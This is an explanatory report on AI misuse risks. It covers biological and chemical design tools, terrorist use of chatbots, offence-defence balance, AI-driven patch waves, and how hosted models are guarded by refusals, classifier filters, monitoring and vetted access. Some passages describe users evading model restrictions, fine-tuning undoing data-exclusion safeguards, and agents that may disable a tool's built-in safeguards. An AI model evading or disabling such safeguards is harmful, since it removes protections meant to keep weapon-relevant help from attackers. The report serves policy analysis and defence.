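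Acting on the weaker claim can still make sense, because unnecessary safeguards would block some scientists' legitimate questions, while waiting for proof of a real danger could mean waiting for an attack. How much weight the precaution deserves depends on how good the tests are. Ho and Berg (2025) questioned the tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, soon after Anthropic's decision. Once models outscore experts on knowledge tests, a company can no longer use a low score to rule out danger from a new model, whether or not the model would help anyone do lab work.

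A decision to add safeguards does not guarantee that they work. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' restrictions. This is weak evidence about Anthropic's stricter protections, because Opus 4 came out halfway through the study and only 11% of participants used it.

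## Could AI help create new biological, chemical or other weapons?

Researchers have already used AI models built for science to design new, working proteins and viruses that infect bacteria. But a weapon takes much more than a design, and public assessments from 2025 and 2026 don't report that anyone has built one with such a model. In the best-documented cases of attackers consulting a chatbot, the weapon was an explosive device, which people could learn about long before AI.

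The novice trials tested whether AI helps beginners with biology that experts already understand. Design models raise a different worry, that they might help experts make something worse than anything that exists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes the first effect as lowering barriers to entry and the second as raising the ceiling of harm.

### How design models differ from chatbots

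A chatbot learns mainly from text, so it can mostly tell a user what people have written about proteins. A biological design tool learns directly from DNA or protein sequences, which are strings of letters that represent the building blocks of these molecules. Chemical design tools learn from the structures of molecules.

A scientist using molecular design software first chooses a property, such as attaching tightly to a protein that a cancer depends on. The software generates candidate molecules and predicts how strongly each would show that property. It keeps the best ones, generates variations on them and repeats the process until the scientist has a ranked list.

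A high score is only a prediction. If the software wrongly rates a useless molecule as excellent, the search will pick it, so mistakes tend to collect at the top of the list. Bengio and colleagues note that AI-generated designs often fail in the laboratory. The tools still speed up research, because testing their designs takes much less time than inventing designs by hand.

A handful of large companies build the best chatbots, but universities produced most of the 1,196 biological models in Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which covers releases since September 2024. The largest training runs for biology used about a hundredth of the computing power of frontier ones. According to GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, computing power is a good guide to the risks of a chatbot but may be a poor one for biological tools. A law that covers only models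 trained with enormous computing power could therefore miss the riskiest biological tools.

### The drug-discovery experiment of 2022

Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Sean Ekins and a colleague carried out the best-known experiment on misusing a design tool. Ekins runs Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for new medicines. He writes in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the experiment began with a conference organised by Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The company's software normally steered away from molecules that were likely to be toxic, but for the conference the team made it look for them.

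In under six hours, the software proposed 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. Some were known chemical weapons that had not been in the training data. Others were new, and the software predicted some would be even more toxic. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the project as a thought experiment that became a "computational proof", and as a wake-up call for people who use AI to discover drugs.

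The team published its account of the experiment but not the new molecules. It did not make any of the molecules or check whether anyone could.

Such a list is a long way from a weapon. The toxicity scores are estimates, least reliable for molecules unlike those the software was trained on. The software also did not help with the remaining steps. A chemist would still need a way to make the molecule, starting materials that suppliers and governments may be watching, and equipment to produce it without an accident. The product would then have to survive storage and reach its victims.

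von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, dismissed the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons as an unreasonable fear, "as if we didn't already have enough of them". He has a point. An attacker who can't make a known substance gains nothing from thousands of unknown ones. The best reply is that doctors and inspectors might take longer to recognise something new. That advantage would matter mainly to a state or a well-equipped group with its own chemists, so the experiment is better evidence about expert misuse than about novices.

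### Viruses designed by a genome model

Unlike the 2022 team, some biologists have made what their models designed. King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, reported the first complete genomes designed by generative AI. The team announced the result in 2025 and published it in *Science* in August 2026.

The viruses were bacteriophages, or phages, which infect bacteria, not people. The researchers used ΦX174 as a template, a phage that biologists have studied for decades and that has only 11 genes and about 5,400 letters of DNA. Its host was a harmless strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. To design new genomes, they used two genome language models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. After extra training on the template's relatives, the models generated thousands of genomes.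 The researchers filtered these with software and had nearly 300 of them made. Sixteen, or about 5%, produced working phages.

Some of the 16 differed considerably from anything known in nature. One genome was about 93% similar to its closest natural relatives, and under some guidelines anything below 95% counts as a new species. King and colleagues also tested a mixture of the designed phages on two strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to ΦX174. The mixture soon overcame the resistance, while a similar mixture of natural phages failed. Doctors want treatments like this because resistant infections kill more than 35,000 people a year in the United States.

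In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Patrick Cai of the University of Manchester called the work an important milestone but noted that phage genomes are relatively small. The researchers also started from a natural template, and they could tolerate a failure rate of about 95% because they could test a phage quickly and safely by adding it to harmless bacteria. Nobody has an equally quick and safe way to test whether a new virus would spread among people.

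The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants, out of its training data to prevent it from designing human pathogens. King and colleagues say that the model, as first trained, could not design them. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, the omission also made the model worse at predictions about human viruses. Researchers who work on vaccines and treatments could use such predictions.

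Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* quotes Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, who called the safeguard "commendable" but warned that further training could partly undo it. They left open how easily and how far, but the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a study in which researchers did get past the exclusion, and concludes that filtering the data is not enough by itself. Even so, restoring some of a model's knowledge of human viruses is much easier than designing a virus that works.

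### General models that run the specialised tools

People can increasingly ask a general AI model to operate a biological tool for them. RAND tested whether seven frontier language-model agents could choose a suitable biological tool for a task, then examined closely how they handled two of these tools. The Frontier Model Forum, which cites RAND's work, concluded that agents can already do the first steps of choosing and running a tool. Those steps used to require someone who understood both biology and programming. RAND studied only these early stages, so its results don't show that an agent could complete a design project.

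The Frontier Model Forum warns that an AI agent may be able to reproduce part of a restricted tool's function from published research, and may ignore or disable a tool's built-in safeguards. But having a hosted model run the tool leaves a record with the model's provider, unlike running a downloaded tool directly. Whether agents make misuse easier or harder to detect therefore depends on how soon open-weight models can do the same work.

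### How many biological tools have safeguards?

Very few biological AI models have documented safeguards. Epoch AI found them in 3.2% of the 1,196 models it surveyed, close to the 3% found in the earlier survey of 375 tools mentioned above. More than half of the models with safeguards were frontier language models such as GPT-5.2, which Epoch AI included because they can help with biology. Excluding those language models, the figure was 1.4%, or about 17 models.

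| Survey | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Survey cited by Bengio and colleagues | 375 biological tools | 3% had any safeguards |
| Epoch AI | 1,196 models released since September 2024 | 3.2% had documented safeguards, or 1.4% without frontier language models |
| Global Risk Index | 57 leading biological tools | 13 were of high concern, and 8 of those were fully open source |

These low percentages are a poor measure of danger by themselves, because many biological models do nothing that would interest an attacker and don't need safeguards. The Global Risk Index, by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is more informative because it is based on what each tool could do. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the index rated 13 of 57 leading tools "Red", its level of high concern, and another 15 "Amber", which means they need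 a case-by-case assessment.

Bengio and colleagues give the same result as percentages: 23% of the leading tools had high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. The second figure partly reflects the method, because the index counted ease of access as part of a tool's misuse potential, so open tools were more likely to receive a high rating.

The surveys also differ on how open the models are. Bengio and colleagues write that most biological tools are open-weight, but Epoch AI found published weights for only 23% of the models it surveyed. Many of the others are still fairly open, since 58% of all the models came with the code to run them and 46% with their training data. Most biological models are small compared with chatbots, so a skilled group that has the code and data may be able to train its own copy. Keeping the weights private therefore protects these models less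 than it would protect a frontier model.

Epoch AI did not test whether the safeguards worked. Its staff used AI to extract most of the information from research papers, then checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard. This check catches falsely reported safeguards but not those the AI overlooked. Only 2.5% of the models had a documented risk assessment from before their release. This may be the more worrying number, because a developer who has not assessed a model can't know whether it needs safeguards.

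### Chemical and nuclear weapons

Researchers have studied AI's effect on chemical weapons less than its effect on biological ones, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Bajema and Zarka sum up their experts' view of the chemical field as "incremental gains, not a revolution". The 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway suggests why. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained chemists and its own production plant, and it released a nerve agent that had been known for decades. The attack killed more than a dozen people, and it would have killed far more if the cult had not had difficulty making and spreading the agent. The cult's chemists did not need a new molecule, though AI might have helped them solve some of their problems.

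Materials matter even more for nuclear weapons. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing enough of either takes large, expensive industrial plants that are hard to hide. Governments guard existing stocks, and international inspectors check declared stocks in most countries. The basic principles of a bomb have been public for generations. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they had a credible design within about three years.

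Bajema and Zarka describe AI's effect on nuclear weapons as "efficiency, not accessibility". A state that already has a programme might use AI to save time, while a group without one would face the same obstacles as before. A specialised model would also need good training data, and the states that have data on nuclear weapons keep most of it secret. Bajema and Zarka think AI could have some indirect effect through machines that turn digital designs into objects, such as 3D printers that make specialised components, although these machines don't produce uranium or plutonium.

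Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so they don't require bomb-grade material. The uplift Amazon measured in this field before changing its model was only in written plans, and participants did not have to obtain any material.

### Explosives and drones

Bombs are much easier to make than any of these weapons, and the clearest criminal cases involve them. On 1 January 2025, a rented Cybertruck exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel and injured seven people. Police said the driver, a serving American soldier who shot himself at the scene, had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion. The sheriff said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said ChatGPT had provided information already available on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity.

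In May 2025, a bomber attacked a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. The FBI said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Prosecutors charged another man with supplying chemicals for the bomb.

These cases show that attackers consult chatbots, but not that the chatbots made the attacks possible. The soldier belonged to the US Army's special forces and had far more relevant training than most people. The Palm Springs bomber had a supplier for materials, which a chatbot could not provide. Investigators can't measure the uplift in either case because they can't know what each man would have done with a search engine instead.

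Saving even a little effort may matter to someone acting alone. The terrorism researchers Broekaert and Clarke say violent extremists have used AI for operational planning. They argue that tools that make attacks easier to plan are especially useful to decentralised movements such as al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, and to the individuals they inspire, who often have no experienced accomplice to ask.

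An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) therefore urged AI companies to give conventional attacks about as much weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire experts in terrorism. The formula from the first section supports part of this argument. Because the materials for a conventional bomb are easier to get, better information can lead to more completed attacks, whereas most people who tried to make a nuclear weapon would fail however good their information was. But a typical bombing does far less harm than an epidemic might, so it isn't clear that conventional attacks deserve equal weight. Refusals may also achieve less against conventional attacks, because an attacker who can't get an answer from a chatbot can often find it elsewhere.

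A chatbot might give advice on using drones, but AI software on the aircraft can also help to steer it or recognise objects, and armies have begun to use such features. Public assessments of terrorist use mostly describe what could happen. Bajema and Zarka list drones among the technologies through which AI could affect the physical world, and Broekaert and Clarke write of AI's "potential to augment various weapons systems". The Islamic State was already dropping small bombs from modified hobby drones in Iraq and Syria around 2017, years before ChatGPT. Extremists may get the newer features by buying ordinary products. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects them to exploit AI opportunistically in this way as it becomes part of everyday software, with an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It considers propaganda and recruitment likely to be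 among the most important uses.

### Forecasts of a first AI-enabled terrorist attack

Some researchers think a much larger attack is plausible enough to plan for. In October 2026, the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out what could have caused it. Casper and colleagues examined how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. They described two hypothetical scenarios and made nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

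The predictions are forecasts of how the first attack would happen, not findings about a known plot. Nobody can score them fully until an attack occurs, and a single attack would be a small sample. A pre-mortem is a good way to find weak points, but it assumes the disaster happens, so it can't establish how likely the disaster is. Forecasters in this field were also badly wrong about the laboratory trial of novices.

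The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, published in May 2026, is more sceptical. It argues that many of the feared uses of AI are still hypothetical and based more on worst-case speculation than on anything terrorists have done. Historically, terrorists have preferred cheap, accessible, reliable and adaptable technology to sophisticated inventions. That record is a good reason to doubt that the next attacker will use a genome model. It is less reassuring about general chatbots, because they are already cheap and easy to use, and terrorists would have more reason to adopt them as the models become more reliable.

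## Does wide access help attackers or defenders more?

Whether wide access to AI helps attackers or defenders more depends on how quickly defenders can turn knowledge into protection. Defenders can often fix a software flaw within weeks of finding it, so wide access should eventually favour them in software, though attackers may gain first. In biology it probably favours attackers, because protecting people from a new disease takes months or years. Defences against false beliefs are slow and only partly effective.

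### When both sides get better tools

Scholars of war call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how it changes when both sides invest more in a conflict. In their models of invasions and hacking, extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Two small armies leave gaps along a border, and an invader can mass its troops at one of them. If both armies grow large enough, the defender can cover the whole border.

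In the hacking model, both sides search the same software for flaws, and attackers can use only the ones that defenders have missed:

*usable flaws = flaws attackers find × share of all flaws that defenders miss*

Suppose the software has 100 flaws. If each side finds 10 at random, attackers can use about 9 that defenders missed. If AI helps each side find 50, attackers can use about 25. At 90 each, the number falls back to about 9, and at 100 it is zero. Better tools for everyone therefore help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and help defenders after that.

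Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the flaws attackers find are unrelated to the ones defenders find, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that twice the effort finds twice as many flaws until none are left. The first assumption may be too pessimistic, because if both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. The second is too optimistic, because companies keep releasing new code.

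The model also treats a flaw as harmless once defenders find it. If they repair only half of the flaws they find, attackers have about 38 usable flaws when each side finds 50, and 50 when each side finds all 100. The number never falls as both sides find more. Under the model's other assumptions, giving everyone better tools helps defenders only if they repair more than half of the flaws they find. Many intruders also don't need an undiscovered flaw, as the attacks of autumn 2026 showed.

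Some conflicts may never shift in the defender's favour. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a warship under missile attack. Interceptors sometimes miss, and the ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them, so more missiles on both sides mean more hits on the ship. They show that heavy investment on both sides ends up favouring a defender who can stop an attack at any fully covered point and can eventually cover every point. The balance could also shift where these conditions fail, but their model doesn't guarantee it.

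### When publishing knowledge helps defence

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research makes everyone safer, even though people could misuse it. Publication adds little to the danger if attackers would have learned the findings anyway or can't apply them. It helps defenders if the findings are new to them, a remedy exists, and the remedy can spread easily.

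On this account, the attackers who gain most are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone" and note that ready-made code widens it to include less skilled people. An AI model that does part of the work should widen it further.

Shevlane and Dafoe consider only deliberate misuse and leave out the other benefits of open science. They reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and tell researchers to ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. This approach conflicts with judging each release by its marginal risk. If the whole field followed Shevlane and Dafoe's rule, small increases in risk would not accumulate, but a developer who follows it alone may give up the benefits of publishing without preventing any harm.

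Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing research is riskier in AI than in computer security, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits that are hard to change. They wrote when the main worry was fake text and voices. Their conclusion fits less well when AI is used to find software flaws, since programmers can repair those.

### Why software, disease and belief differ

A software company can often write a patch in a few weeks and send it to millions of computers automatically. Physical objects are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the master-key system.

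Human bodies are even harder to protect. There is still no HIV vaccine after four decades of work. Covid-19 vaccines arrived exceptionally fast, but regulators authorised the first ones almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and health services needed many more months to give the doses. Knowing how to make something dangerous may also be little help in stopping it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

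Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for later work. Defenders can't prepare a vaccine for every pathogen that someone might make, so the model gives less reason for optimism about pathogens than about software. Defenders can reduce this disadvantage with measures that work against many diseases at once, such as protective equipment and early detection.

As an example of deception, Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. Telling everyone to be suspicious may lead people to disbelieve things that are true. Automatic detection gives only limited help. The developers of Grover, an AI model that wrote fake news, found that the articles that got past its detector were harder to detect afterwards.

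Defenders against disinformation have some advantages. Large platforms employ many AI researchers, so they may understand a new technique before propagandists do. Platforms can also close accounts, and most of the measured effect of AI persuasion fades within months. But propagandists can always invent new false claims, so defenders can't finish the job as they might when fixing a program's flaws.

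### The vulnerable world argument

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued that new technology rarely changes the balance between attack and defense, partly because death rates in conflicts show no long-run trend. O'Keefe replied in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that death rates don't measure this balance, though the lack of a trend hints at some kind of stability. Deaths also depend on how often people choose to fight. The history of wars is also a poor guide to what a few individuals could do with a much more powerful technology.

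In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Nuclear weapons turned out to need materials that are very hard to produce, and he asks what would have happened if anyone could have made them from household items. He hypothesises that some future technology will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become far better at preventing crimes and at cooperating. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

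Bostrom assumes that in today's world, police can't reliably stop a small group from acting in secret, countries have no dependable way to solve shared problems when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

If enough people have the means, somebody will probably succeed. The invented example in the first section had 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If AI triples each attempt's chance to 3%, the chance of at least one success rises to 95%.

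How much a single successful attack matters depends on the damage it does. Bostrom imagines a semi-skilled team of five that needs a year to make a weapon. Most cities would probably survive if the weapon were a small nuclear bomb, but civilisation probably wouldn't last more than a few years if it were a disease that could kill billions. Many smaller attacks could also add up to devastation, but only if each were very easy to carry out.

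Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. Present AI doesn't meet his description, since the difficulty of getting materials and doing laboratory work still stops most people who might try to make such a weapon. A period of vulnerability can also end if someone invents a good enough protection. The argument gives more reason to worry about biological weapons than about propaganda or ordinary hacking, because a contagious disease could keep spreading after a single successful attack.

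### The adaptation window

When a capability will spread sooner or later, defenders need to know how long they have to adapt. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". Reaching a given level of ability gets much cheaper after someone first reaches it, so a restriction usually only delays the spread.

Toner measures the buffer from the point when people can clearly forecast a capability, before it appears. Better forecasting therefore lengthens the buffer, as does a later open release. The lag of four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking covers only the time after a closed model's release.

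That can be compared with how long organisations take to install patches. Verizon's study of more than 13,000 organisations found a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. Industrial equipment takes longer. SecurityWeek's *Organizations Still Not Patching OT Due to Disruption Concerns* describes a survey of 150 executives in which most said they installed patches quarterly or less often. (OT, or operational technology, means the computers that run physical equipment.)

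The table assumes that defenders find a flaw on the day a new closed model appears and that the supplier needs 30 days to write a patch. It counts four months as 120 days and seven months as 210.

| Who installs the patch | Time to install | Total, with the supplier's 30 days | If attackers get the capability in 4 months | If they get it in 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large organisation, at Verizon's median | 43 days | 73 days | 47 days to spare | 137 days to spare |
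| Industrial site that patches quarterly | Up to 90 days | Up to 120 days | Just in time at worst | At least 90 days to spare |
| Industrial site that patches yearly | Up to 365 days | Up to 395 days | Up to 275 days late | Up to 185 days late |

A large organisation seems to have enough time only if defenders find the flaw early. If they find it on day 60, the organisation finishes on day 133, which is too late in the four-month case.

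The organisations fully repaired only 26% of the critical flaws on the American government's list of those that attackers are known to exploit. Because that is less than half, the 43-day median presumably covers only the flaws that organisations finished repairing, which leaves out the worst cases. Incomplete repairs matter because an intruder may need only one computer that still has the flaw.

Some industrial equipment will not be patched within any window of this length. The security firm SEQRED writes in *Vulnerability management in OT environments* that such equipment lasts 15 to 25 years and that the manufacturer must approve each patch, so patching can take months or never happen. Operators also have reason to wait, because a failed update in a factory or power station can stop production or endanger people. SANS, a security training organisation, recommends planning maintenance and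 judging which flaws matter rather than patching everything at once. Sites can also protect old machines without a patch by disconnecting them from the internet.

According to Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a head start helps defenders only if they have protection in place before attackers obtain a substitute for the model and before the public gets access to it. Commey's illustrative example assumes that well-resourced attackers need about a year on average to find a substitute. If defenders take four months on average to put protection in place, they have a 56% chance of meeting the condition with a four-month head start and a 68% chance with a seven-month one. If they take two months on average, their chance with a four-month head start rises to 78%. In this example, halving the time defenders need helps more than restricting access for three extra months.

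Selected organisations got such a head start through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Others depended on their suppliers to pass on the benefit as patches.

### The race to patch

Verizon's data end in October 2025, so the delays were growing before the most capable hacking models appeared. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, analysed the patching records that the security company Qualys supplied for the study. Each record covers one flaw on one system. The number of records for flaws on the government's list grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Organisations repaired more than ever in 2025, but 35% of these cases were still open 28 days after the government listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. About 9%, or 47 million, had no prospect of being repaired soon.

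Abbasi gives a median repair time of nine days, far below Verizon's 43, probably because Abbasi counts each affected system separately, while Verizon counts a repair as finished only when an organisation has fixed them all. Qualys sells automated patching, so it has an interest in concluding that people can't keep up, but the growth in workload is hard to dismiss.

AI adds to defenders' workload by finding flaws faster. In May 2026, The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reported that the National Cyber Security Centre had told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. According to Computer Weekly, Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, expected a "forced correction" of weaknesses that suppliers had left in their products for years. Some programmes for reporting flaws, including curl's, have already closed because they received more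 reports than they could handle, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*.

Patches can also help attackers. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Are you ready for the patch wave* explains that attackers can study an update to learn what it repaired, then attack organisations that haven't installed it. Organisations therefore have a strong reason to install patches quickly, but doing so leaves less time to test them.

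### The outages of November 2026

A run of failures in November 2026 drew public attention to that trade-off. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) gives the causes that the organisations reported.

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and workplace tools, worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
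| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, which grounded US flights for over four hours | A malfunction |
| 16 November | Transactions at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store, music and support services | An internal update |
| 17 November | A classified internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. The stated causes were different and mostly ordinary, which supports these statements.

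The NSA's outage was probably connected indirectly to AI. In October, a security alert had urged organisations to patch PHP, a programming language behind many websites, after AI helped find serious flaws in it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the patching had caused some NSA systems to "not come back up". Several other sources gave the same explanation, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. But Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, reported that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw. The agency called the work "scheduled routine maintenance", which doesn't sound like an urgent patch.

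No similar evidence connects the other outages to AI. Microsoft didn't say what its summer fix was for, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a security patch.

### How small failures add up

None of these failures was a catastrophe. Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, reports that the NSA's network trouble lasted most of a week, but the agency could still support the president's trip to Asia. But many small failures can overload the people and services that everyone relies on for recovery.

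Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 organisations each install ten urgent patches a month and that one patch in 1,000 causes a three-day outage. That makes ten outages a month, with an average of one under way at any time. If AI triples the number of patches, and rushed testing doubles the share that cause outages, there are 60 outages a month and an average of six under way at any time. If the available repair specialists can handle only three at once, the others must wait, so outages last longer and more of them overlap.

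Recovery and public reaction can both add to the strain. The NSA staggered its employees' arrival because logging in put the heaviest load on the weakened network. Airlines had to rearrange flights after the grounding ended. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) reported that the November outages set off panic buying, which can empty shops that still have working suppliers.

Frequent accidents also make attacks harder to recognise, because investigators have to check each failure for signs of an intruder. The same month, someone did break into an unclassified CIA system that handled publicly available intelligence. Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported that it was unclear who was responsible or what information the intruder had accessed.

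## How do companies control who can use a hosted model?

No single safeguard on a hosted model is reliable, so AI companies combine several. For their most capable models, they also check who the user is. Tests published in 2026 suggest that the best filters are hard to bypass. But they also block many honest biologists and security specialists, so Anthropic and OpenAI now give vetted users looser safeguards.

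### What each layer catches

Companies test a model before release to learn which of its abilities they need to guard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested the model's hacking ability with the safeguards off. It also judged that the model fell short of Anthropic's threshold for helping to make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Such tests delay the release, and they can't cover everything users will try, as OpenAI learned when people used GPT-3 for medical spam.

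Trained refusals block people who ask for something plainly harmful or admit a bad purpose. They cost little to run because the model itself does the refusing. They work badly against people who hide their purpose, as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign did with Claude. A company can train a model to refuse more requests that look suspicious, but the model will then refuse more honest users too.

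Filters, or classifiers, are separate AI systems that check requests and answers. Anthropic's filter for hacking has two stages. A fast first check screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes as it processes text) and sends anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on the exploit-building benchmark ExploitBench, the filter flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. These were ordinary benchmark runs, so they don't show how well the filter works against someone trying to evade it. Because of the delay, a user may also get some help before being blocked. The main drawback of filters is that they also flag some harmless use.

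Monitoring can catch misuse that is visible only across many requests, but it requires the company to keep records, so users lose some privacy. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It promised to log each time a person looked at the data and not to train models on it. Some customers had contracts under which Anthropic stored nothing, and they objected. The company has since designed a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage.

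A company can ban users it catches misusing a model, but by then some misuse has already happened, and they can return under another name. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes distillation campaigns that used thousands of fake accounts. Identity checks make new accounts harder to get, but they also require honest users to give up their anonymity and trust the company with their documents.

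### Why most alarms are false

A filter can be very accurate and still be wrong about nearly every request it flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in every million requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would flag about 10 harmful ones and 5,000 harmless ones.

*true alarms = 10 × 99% ≈ 10*

*false alarms = 999,990 × 0.5% ≈ 5,000*

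Only about one alarm in 500 comes from a harmful request. Harmless requests are so common that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. If an employee spent five minutes on each alarm, checking them all would take more than 400 hours per million requests. This is a strong reason to block requests automatically and have people review only a few cases.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it clears 90% of the false alarms and keeps 99% of the real ones, about 500 false alarms remain for the same 10 harmful requests. The company could also make the filter less sensitive, but the filter would then miss more harmful requests, which may be acceptable for spam but much less so for biological weapons.

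The average error rate also doesn't show who gets blocked. False alarms fall mostly on people whose honest work resembles misuse. Suppose that 10,000 of the million requests concern advanced biology or hacking, and that all the false alarms fall among them. The filter then blocks half of the specialists' honest requests and none of anyone else's. A virologist could find the model useless even though the overall error rate is 0.5%.

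### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic at first avoided the problem of filtering Claude Mythos Preview by giving access only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software before attackers had equally capable models.

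By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors. It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

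This was still a tiny group compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers that Anthropic, in the same announcement, estimated would probably need such tools. The company declined to name the newcomers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders couldn't properly judge the selection. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a report that they included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. It also pointed out that selective access lets the two companies earn money from hacking skills that they consider too dangerous to sell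 openly.

Anthropic both set the standard its safeguards had to meet for a general release and decided when they had met it. On 2 June, it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public and described the new safeguards as robust enough. The work may have been almost finished on 2 June, since the company later said it had doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch.

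When Fable 5's filters detect a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, it tells the user and passes the request to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing outright. Anthropic's Dianne Penn gave the example of a student who asks for help finding flaws in software and gets an answer from Opus, teiss reported. A false alarm is less of a problem this way because the user still gets an answer. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, which has no such filter for hacking.

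According to Anthropic, Fable 5 switched to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct alarms, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. It also counts sessions, which can contain many requests. At the invented error rate of 0.5% per request, with errors spread evenly, about 5% of ten-request sessions would have at least one false alarm.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended both models in June because of a government order. When they returned, Anthropic again offered a filtered version to the public and a less restricted one to selected users.

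### Complaints from biologists and security researchers

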